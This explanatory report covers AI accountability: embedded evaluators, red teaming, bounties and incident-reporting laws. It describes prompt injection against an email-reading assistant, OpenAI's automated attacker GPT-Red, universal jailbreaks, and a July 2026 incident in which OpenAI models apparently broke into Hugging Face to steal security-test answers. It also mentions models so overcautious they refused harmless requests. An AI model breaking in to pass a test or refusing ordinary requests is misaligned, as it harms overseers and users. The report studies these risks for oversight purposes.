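Two weeks before the accord, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting evaluators inside the companies. Each leading developer would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei saw this as the way to make any promise to slow down verifiable. He committed Anthropic to it immediately, without waiting for other companies.

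Evaluators who worked in the company's offices would solve several of the problems in the example above. They could see internal models, notice when a configuration changed and hear from the engineers what had gone wrong. The arrangement resembles AVERI's third level in length and depth. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see things as the staff do.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, a comparison that gives some cause for concern. Carmen Segarra, an examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who worked inside Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She later released recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her criticism. Non-profit evaluators also lack the legal powers of bank examiners and can do only what the company has agreed to.

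In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined legislation that would go further, with five elements:

- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and auditing by outsiders
- embedded evaluators
- limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors
- government control over the pace at which the most advanced models develop

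The government would be able to block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he thought was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Karpf's response to the September essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself. It pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to go public. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour.

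Karpf's objection is weaker against the November plan, because a law the government enforces is not self-regulation. It still applies to the voluntary steps, in which Anthropic decides whom to admit and could presumably ask them to leave. As for Sacks's charge, the cost of auditing is unlikely to keep competitors out, since even a level 2 audit would cost little compared with training a leading model if AVERI's estimates are right. Government power to block training could do more to protect the leading companies, depending on who designed the tests and how much newcomers had to do to pass them. But a waiting period would mostly restrain the companies with the strongest models, which in November included Anthropic.

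### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Even an auditor with good access depends on employees being willing to talk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about contact with METR. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October, and OpenAI explained them publicly a week later. A Jasmine Wang was also a lead author of the 2020 report, but the news reports do not establish that she is the same person.

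OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publish details of what they had shared or with whom.

The researchers disagreed. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.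 Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The three also wrote in the letter that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can invite an outside evaluator and still have legitimate rules about what its staff may share, and an employee can break those rules while trying to help the evaluator. Without seeing the messages or the policies, outsiders can't judge whether the researchers shared something they should have protected or whether OpenAI used a minor breach as a pretext.

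Whichever account is right, an engineer at OpenAI now has a reason to say less to METR. A written agreement between OpenAI and METR could reassure staff by listing what they may discuss and protecting anyone who stays within the list. California's legal protections mainly cover reports to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, so they might not apply to an employee who speaks too freely to an evaluator the company has hired.

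## Red teaming

An auditor checks whether a developer's statements are accurate, while a red team attacks the developer's systems to find problems that nobody has described yet. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning from the security literature that people who mistake a red-team exercise for an audit may share less about their weak points.

### The proposals of 2018 and 2020

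In 2018, Brundage and colleagues presented red teaming as a practice for AI developers to adopt from computer security. Participants in the Oxford workshop had considered it clearly valuable.

Brundage and colleagues thought red teaming would be especially useful in two areas. The first was hacking with AI, where staged attacks could show how much skill an attacker needed and which defences worked. Their model was the Cyber Grand Challenge, the Pentagon research agency's contest between automated hacking systems, but they wanted to include a wider range of attacks, such as tricking people. The second was adversarial examples, such as the altered stop sign. Researchers had published many papers on how to fool machine learning systems but had barely begun to test systems in everyday use.

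The 2018 report left open whether a red team could find most of the serious flaws in an AI system, or whether there were too many ways to attack one. It also didn't settle who should run the exercises, what would motivate them to do so, or how organisations could share the lessons without teaching attackers.

By 2020, a growing number of AI companies had red teams, though few had much expertise in planning for attackers. In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues proposed that red teaming could also provide evidence about the developer. A company cannot list risks it has not thought of, so its safety claims are more believable if people with an attacker's outlook have looked for those risks. But they added that a red team should increase trust only if its methods work and the company can show that it uses them, since any company can announce that it has a red team.

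The Verifiable Claims report also proposed a community of red-teaming professionals from different organisations, who would concentrate on one well-defined part of AI. Its members could publish good practices, study cases together and warn the whole industry about common weaknesses. Small companies could share the cost of a team they could not afford alone. But the companies with the most to learn from each other might also be close competitors, as in self-driving cars, and unwilling to reveal their designs. Members might also all adopt the same methods, miss the same flaws and feel safer than they were.

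### How an exercise works

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of steps that would also suit a company planning to release, for example, an assistant that reads customers' email and books their travel.

The company starts with a *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm, how, and to whom. One threat is a stranger who sends a customer an email containing instructions for the assistant, hoping the assistant will follow them and send back private information. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*.

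The choice of testers depends on the threat model. OpenAI prioritized natural science and cybersecurity when testing GPT-4, and misinformation and bias when testing the image generator DALL-E 3. The travel assistant would need security specialists and perhaps someone who has investigated travel fraud.

The company then decides which version of the product the testers will attack.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
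|---|---|---|
| Before any safety measures | What the model might do without restraint | Hard to use, and unlike the final product |
| With some safety measures | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | Still unlike the final product |
| With most safety measures | Whether filters and other outer defences work | May lack the monitoring that customers' accounts will have |
| Already released | How the whole product stands up to attack | Customers are already exposed to any flaw |

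Testers' instructions can be broad or narrow. Broad ones can reveal unexpected problems, but Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with little time kept returning to whichever subject produced bad answers most easily. Testers usually record what they typed, what the system did and how serious they think it was.

Someone then has to score the results, and sometimes no existing rule covers them. People testing spoken conversation with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test to detect any departure from the assistant's set voice. The 2020 report recommended red teaming to find unforeseen problems like this one.

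Finally, the company repairs the flaws and tests again. It should repeat the attacks that worked and try variations on them. It should also try ordinary requests, because a crude repair can make a product useless. Feffer and colleagues mention models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

A company can turn successful attacks into automatic tests for later versions of its system. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many variations on the testers' requests, then checked automatically whether the system refused them or reworded them safely.

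### Why finding nothing proves little

When a red team finds no flaws, the system may be sound or the team may have been unlucky. Suppose that each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a certain flaw, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 1,000 attempts all miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The team would need about 3,000 attempts to bring that down to 5%. If customers make a million similar attempts after the release, they will run into the flaw about 1,000 times.

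Real attempts are not independent, which can help or hurt a tester's chances. A tester who learns from each failure does better than one who guesses from scratch each time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, confirmed this at OpenAI with an AI model as the attacker, which succeeded more often in the same number of tries when it could revise its attack after seeing the result. Determined criminals can also revise their attacks, so a test made up of unrelated guesses will underestimate them.

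Red team members may all think alike. If none of them tests a certain subject, the team will miss any flaws there, however many attempts it makes on other subjects.

### Early exercises, 2022 to 2024

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's first large red-teaming exercise, which collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The researchers saw none that asked for malicious programs, even though the models had been trained partly on computer code. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid by the task, and some workers saved time by reusing one template with a few words changed.

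In Anthropic's study, each worker talked with an assistant and tried to make it say harmful things, without knowing which model they were talking to. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave Anthropic data for training safer models. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers compared models of three sizes and four types. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the other types showed no clear trend. The hardest to attack was a system that generated 16 replies and kept only the least harmful, though it often resisted attacks by being evasive.

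Ganguli and colleagues also had other people re-rate 1,000 of the attacks. Agreement on which ones had succeeded was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If half the attacks count as successes, 0.49 means that two raters agree about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A company that reports a lower rate of successful attacks may therefore have a safer model or raters who are stricter about what counts as a success.

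OpenAI began using outside red teams in 2022, with DALL-E 2, and chose experts rather than crowdworkers. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting testers for GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually involved more than 50 people, in fields from chemistry to law. They tested early versions of the model, then tested it again after OpenAI added safeguards. The company acknowledged that most of these experts were highly educated or had industry experience and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced the risks they noticed.

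The 2020 report's influence is unusually clear here, since OpenAI quoted the report's definition of red teaming word for word. The definition in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is very similar. Both describe a structured effort to "find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated red teams. The similarity suggests that the order's drafters borrowed from the report, but the order cites no source that would confirm it.

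In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had voluntarily promised the White House that insiders and outsiders would test their models before release. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Red teaming also became a public event in August 2023, when visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, attacked language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House account, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. The event drew 2,244 people, who sent more than 165,000 messages, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each person sent about 74 messages on average, enough to try a few ideas but not to study a model in depth.

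The following year's event was less spectacular and closer to the idea of verifiable claims. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), participants examined one model and practised reporting its flaws, using free software from the British government's AI institute. The organisers asked for flaws that the developer's model card did not cover, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, so finding one showed that the card was incomplete.

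### Current practice

By 2026, red teaming was routine at the leading companies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which in-house and outside specialists test a model before release and the company summarises their findings in a public "system card". Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

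Companies also test whole products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on Microsoft's experience of imitating real attacks on complete systems. Such testing matters for a product like the travel assistant, because a model that is safe in conversation may become dangerous once it can read email and spend money.

The biggest change is automation. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026, is a model trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. In each round of training, GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making an assistant reveal simulated private data, and one place to put its attack, such as a web page the assistant will read. It can practise on the assistant and revise its attack before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack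 works, while the assistant earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Both learn from the result, so each trains against a stronger opponent in later rounds.

GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red teamers had in scenarios from a late-2025 competition. It also found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and fooled an AI running a real vending machine. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train each production model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues still consider the problem far from solved.

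This greatly reduces the problem of too few attempts. It helps less with the unforeseen problems that motivated the 2020 proposal, because training rewards GPT-Red only for kinds of failure that somebody has already defined. For example, training a system to steal data would not reward it for reporting that an assistant had started imitating its user's voice.

People still do much of the exploring in red teaming. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists 17 studies in which people wrote the attacks, 11 of them from 2025 or 2026. But companies do not always commit to open-ended exploration by outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 10% on this point. The developer had praised its "strong network" of red teamers but had not promised any process for finding new kinds of risk.

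### The charge of "security theatre"

Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that red teaming came close to "security theatre" when companies and officials offered it as an answer to every worry about AI. The term refers to measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much. They examined six exercises, including the first DEF CON event and those on GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. All six found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release a model. The organisers published specific examples of the harm in only three cases, and it was often impossible to tell whether anyone had fixed the problems.

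The lack of cancelled releases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer that finds flaws, fixes them and then releases the model has used its red team well. There were also only six cases, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledged that companies may do more in private than they disclose. They also found that every exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

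But the critics are right that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer makes good use of its red team if they see neither the findings nor the repairs. An internal team may be reluctant to recommend stopping a release, and an external team usually cannot stop one. Feffer and colleagues listed questions to settle for each exercise. For example, the organisers should decide how much risk is acceptable before it starts and name the person responsible for repairs afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues partly agreed, writing that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. Independent audits could check whether both are in place.

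*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also objects that most exercises stop as soon as the model produces something harmful, and that few compare the output with what a person could have found through an ordinary web search. A red team may therefore report that a model gave dangerous instructions without knowing whether they would help anyone. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which had a comparison group without AI, shows how to find out. A company could hardly run such a trial for every finding, but it could for the most dangerous subjects.

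### What the term now covers

The American military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for people who played the Soviet Union. In AI, the term now covers hired crowds, invited experts, competitions and programs that attack other programs. Feffer and colleagues counted 104 research papers on red teaming and related attacks, with widely different methods and assumptions about what an attacker could do. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the term could confuse readers and give false assurance. It said it was working on clearer terms but kept this one for simplicity.

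Feffer and colleagues conceded that "red teaming" might still be useful as a "big tent" term for many kinds of testing. Such a broad term seems reasonable for a conference, but a law or a company's promise needs more detail, because a developer could truthfully say it had red-teamed a model after an afternoon with ten volunteers or after six months with specialists.

The term's range of targets has also narrowed. The 2020 definition included attacks on plans and organisations as well as technical systems, but the one in Biden's order mentioned only AI systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for concentrating on technical flaws in models, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that testers favour risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused a public controversy. Testers with these preferences would be more likely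 to look for rude chatbot answers than for weaknesses in how a company supervises its tests, such as the one that the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 exposed at OpenAI.

### The burden on testers

Red teaming involves imagining cruel or criminal things and reading what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues warned that this can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, whose experience developers often need. They recommended informed consent, fair pay and mental health support.

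Anthropic had taken some of these precautions in 2022. Its crowdworkers received clear warnings and could avoid any subject they found upsetting. The people who rated the attacks could preview a conversation and skip it. In a survey, these raters scored how upset they felt at an average of 0.31 out of 4, and several wrote that they enjoyed the work. These results are encouraging but limited, because they come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work distressing might have already left.

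Automation can spare people much of this reading, but the attacks left for human experts may be the most disturbing or dangerous. As models become more capable, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is harmful.

### Whether a shared community formed

Parts of the 2020 proposal have come about. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers alone to collect its attacks, and published them partly for people who could not afford to collect their own. Microsoft and OpenAI have described their methods at length, and anyone can use the British institute's testing software. Public exercises have continued. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an American pilot in late 2024 and a challenge organised by Singapore on bias across nine countries and languages. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and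 published the results.

It is harder to find the standing group that Brundage and colleagues had in mind, in which professionals from competing companies would regularly compare findings. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had worked "in isolation" and would have liked help with basic questions such as who should do the testing and what counts as success. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark, had co-written one or both of the earlier reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gave companies a place to discuss such questions, but at first it too complained that AI red teaming had no clear definition.

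The main obstacle, which the 2020 report identified, is that publishing a list of successful attacks may embarrass a company, help a competitor or help criminals. Publishing general methods carries little risk. *AI Integrity* (June 2026) was still calling for a programme to share lessons from such attacks. It proposed that the US government pay expert teams to try to tamper with leading companies' AI systems, starting with a pilot and adding two or three volunteer companies in the second year. The government would classify the detailed results and give the participating companies only anonymised lessons.

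## Bounties and the sharing of AI incidents

The developer chooses the members of a red team, so the team will miss whatever they don't think of. A bounty lets anyone look for problems, and a shared record of incidents lets one company learn from another's failures. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues thought both practices were rare in AI mainly because the incentives were wrong.

Someone who spends a month showing that a chatbot treats some groups unfairly may get a publication out of it, but the company owes them nothing and may close their account. A developer that discloses its own failure is in a worse position. Suppose disclosure costs it $5 million in lost business, and the lesson saves each of nine competitors $1 million. The industry gains $4 million overall, but none of the savings go to the developer. If all ten companies each disclosed one such failure, each would lose $5 million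 and save $9 million. Even then, each would do best by reading the others' reports and not disclosing its own failure.

### From security bugs to bias and safety

The 2018 report asked whether AI researchers should adopt the computer security practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it. Adversarial examples could fool almost any machine learning system, so privately reporting another one might be pointless, and it was unclear what would count as a fix. The report also asked whether companies would extend their bug bounties to flaws specific to AI. If companies would not, or if the software came from a university with no money for rewards, perhaps a government or charity could pay.

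The 2020 Verifiable Claims Report recommends that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety, an idea its co-author JB Rubinovitz had explored earlier. It suggests that developers list a model's known faults in its model card and pay people who find new ones.

The Verifiable Claims Report left the design of bounties to pilot programs, and much of that design is harder than it is for ordinary software bugs. Security teams set rewards by severity, for instance by how much control a flaw gives an attacker. There is no similar scale for comparing a translation program that renders doctors as male by default with a camera that fails to detect dark-skinned faces. The reward also has to make up for time spent on rejected submissions. If documenting a bias takes 200 hours and the company accepts one submission in four, a $2,000 reward averages $2.50 an hour.

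Claims of bias are also harder to judge than security flaws. A judge can usually confirm a security flaw by repeating the attack, but assessing a claim of bias requires many comparisons and a view about which differences matter. Companies then have to decide what to disclose. A company can advertise a bounty publicly and still keep the submissions private, and Brundage and colleagues warned that the bounty would provide little assurance without clear rules for handling submissions.

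Some faults in AI models cannot be fixed easily, because retraining a model to remove one can create others. Brundage and colleagues thought a developer might still pay for reports of these faults, since users benefit from accurate documentation. They also worried about perverse incentives. For example, badly specified bounties could draw talented people away from more useful work.

### Twitter's bias bounty

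Twitter ran the best-known pilot in the summer of 2021. It examined a program that predicted where people would look first in a photograph and cropped the picture around that point. Users had noticed that the program often chose white faces over black ones. Twitter's own tests found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8% difference in favour of women, and in May the company had stopped using the program for most photographs.

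The contest opened on 30 July and lasted about a week. Twitter gave entrants the model and the cropping code and asked them to design their own assessment of its harms, using both quantitative and qualitative methods. The rubric assigned points to different kinds of harm and adjusted them for factors such as the number of people affected. One of the four judges, Ariel Herbert-Voss, had co-written the 2020 report.

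The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021). Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won $3,500. He generated artificial faces, altered them step by step and found that the model's score tended to rise as a face became slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People* reproduces Twitter's posts about the other winners. The second-placed team showed that the program cropped elderly and disabled people out of group photographs, and the third-placed entrant used bilingual memes to show that it favored Latin script over Arabic. Another prize went to a study of emoji.

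As Brundage and colleagues had hoped, the bounty found problems that Twitter had not looked for in its own tests, which had covered race and gender. But some entries must have been difficult to judge. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* tested photographs of homes and belongings from families with different incomes, and found that the program favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects. It argued that this could cause stereotyping, erasure and under-representation. The measurement may be sound, but people can disagree about how much harm it shows.

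The contest changed little in the product because Twitter had already withdrawn most of the feature. This was an easy case, since the company could publish the findings without having to repair anything. The contest also did not become a regular programme. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and within weeks the company had laid off most of the team that ran the contest. The US Defense Department held a bias bounty for language models in early 2024, with $24,000 in prizes, so a government has at least tried the role that the 2018 report suggested.

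### What the laboratories pay for now

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in April 2023, covered ordinary security flaws but not harmful answers from its models. Soon after the launch, OpenAI had accepted 14 reports with an average payment of $1,287.50, although most rewards were between $200 and $300 (Fortune, 2023).

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not conventional security flaws. Other programmes pay for *universal jailbreaks*, prompts or methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions.

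| Programme | What earns a reward | Highest payment | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, 2026 | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company information, ways around account controls | $7,500 | Anyone who applies |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty, 2026 | A universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons | $50,000 | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic safeguards bounty, 2025 | A universal jailbreak for questions about dangerous weapons | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
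| Google AI bounty, 2025 | Mostly security faults, such as an assistant that an attacker can make unlock a door | $30,000 | Anyone |

To qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, a hidden instruction that hijacks a user's AI agent must work at least half the time, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. This rule saves the judges from investigating attacks that worked only by chance, but it also excludes some dangerous ones. An attack that worked only 10% of the time would still succeed against about 100 of 1,000 users.

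The biology programme has a much narrower target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions from a fresh chat without triggering the moderation system. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent.

A contest with a large prize can still pay most participants little or nothing. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a new set of safeguards. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four who got through every level. That averages about $15 an hour across all participants, but the other 335 received nothing. Outsiders can learn little from an unclaimed prize unless they know how hard people tried to win it. Anthropic published the effort as well as the result, so its contest gave outsiders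 unusually good evidence about the safeguards.

None of the four programmes in the table lists bias in its published scope. OpenAI will consider faults outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation requirement suits engineers but excludes much unfair behaviour, which seldom has a discrete remedy. The laboratories have mostly adopted the part of the 2020 proposal that resembles the bug bounties they already had.

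### Legal protection for testers

A bounty is of little use to a researcher who expects to be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. Their terms of service typically banned the kinds of request that safety testers need to make, and the companies enforced these terms by suspending accounts. Midjourney had repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist who was testing whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films. Southen became a co-author of the paper, as did Peter Henderson, who had also co-written the 2020 report.

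Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers too. Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities or other trusted bodies could vet testers in advance, or companies could review suspensions afterwards through a fair appeals process. A person who reported the flaw promptly and harmed nobody would have a good case on appeal. Third-party vetting matters because a company that picks its own testers can leave out its critics.

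The law has helped only a little. The US Justice Department decided in 2022 not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but that policy does not clearly cover testing for bias and does not stop companies from suing. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' terms of service, which an exemption would not change.

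*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper from a group led by Longpre, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope, and a shared centre to pass reports on. The centre is needed because many AI flaws affect several companies. A prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on its rivals, and a fault in an open-weight model affects every business that has built a product on it. Today the finder has to work out whom to tell, and may tell only one of the companies affected.

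Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI widened its legal safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, though the limits remained vague. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice accept some restrictions on legal action against outside evaluators. But the biology bounty requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable for a prompt that extracts advice about weapons, but if companies applied the same condition to ordinary safety research, testers would have to give up their freedom to publish to get legal protection.

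### The 2020 design for sharing incidents

Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to share failures, including ones nobody outside had noticed. For example, if a company found that its hospital software had started missing sepsis cases after an update, it would tell a neutral third party, which would be contractually bound to secrecy and would remove the company's name and other identifying details. The database's operator would then share the case with other developers, protecting the most sensitive records with encryption and passwords. Researchers paid to study the entries might notice that three companies had reported similar failures after updating the same component.

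Anonymity makes disclosure less risky, but it offers little protection in a small field. If only five companies could have built the system described in a report, readers will probably guess which one did. Readers also cannot tell whether a company has shared all its failures or only the least embarrassing ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that other mechanisms would be needed to determine this.

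Aviation offers a stronger incentive to report mistakes. American pilots can report theirs in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The 2020 design offered no comparable reward because there was no AI regulator to waive penalties.

### The AI Incident Database

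The Partnership on AI opened its AI Incident Database to the public in November 2020. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, led the project. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit set up to run the database, took it over in 2022. Anyone can submit a link to a published report. Editors check whether the report describes a new incident or one already in the database, then give each new incident a number.

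The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before. This increase does not show that AI became more dangerous, because nobody knows how much people used AI, which is needed to calculate the number of incidents per use. If use doubled from 2023 to 2024, that rate fell by about 22%.

The entries also depend on what journalists notice, and they over-represent English-language coverage and stories about famous companies. A fake video of a politician is easy to report, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software may never learn that software was involved. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by Kevin Paeth, McGregor and others, adds that the cause and extent of the harm are often unclear, and that some events are hard to divide into separate incidents.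 For example, a system that gives bad advice to thousands of people over a year could count as one incident or thousands.

The database is a valuable catalogue of what can go wrong, but it implements only the public part of the 2020 design. Private sharing has developed separately. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying abilities. The forum is an industry group, whereas Brundage and colleagues wanted a neutral body, and outsiders do not see most of what its members exchange.

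### Incident reporting becomes law

Brundage and colleagues expected that voluntary sharing might eventually inform government rules, but legislators imposed duties before that sharing had matured. The table shows the main ones in Europe and the United States as of early December 2026.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or the environment; the code of practice adds serious security breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
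| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Similar kinds of serious harm | 2 to 15 days | Mostly national authorities | No routine publication | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
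| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | Enacted in mid-2026 |

The details for the three states come mainly from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

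The EU's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, probably has almost nothing to apply to yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament (2026) approved postponing the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to the chapter on high-risk systems. The article on incidents is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. The same package gives the AI Office a larger role in receiving incident reports, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

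California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
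- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event.

Developers and members of the public can report incidents through a confidential state website. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. Legislators and the governor may receive them, but these copies can omit anything the company considers a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025). The yearly summary must combine the cases and omit the companies' names, according to the text published by CounselStack.

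### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of these laws. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken in to steal the answers to a security test.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a California official testified that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained why the event was likely to fall short. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. The models had evaded restrictions, but it was debatable whether they had deceived OpenAI or merely used every available means to finish the task. It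 was even harder to show that a break-in with limited damage was evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company may have to investigate an event thoroughly to learn whether the law requires a report, even though reporting is meant to produce that information. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice first and details later, and cover less urgent events in periodic reports.

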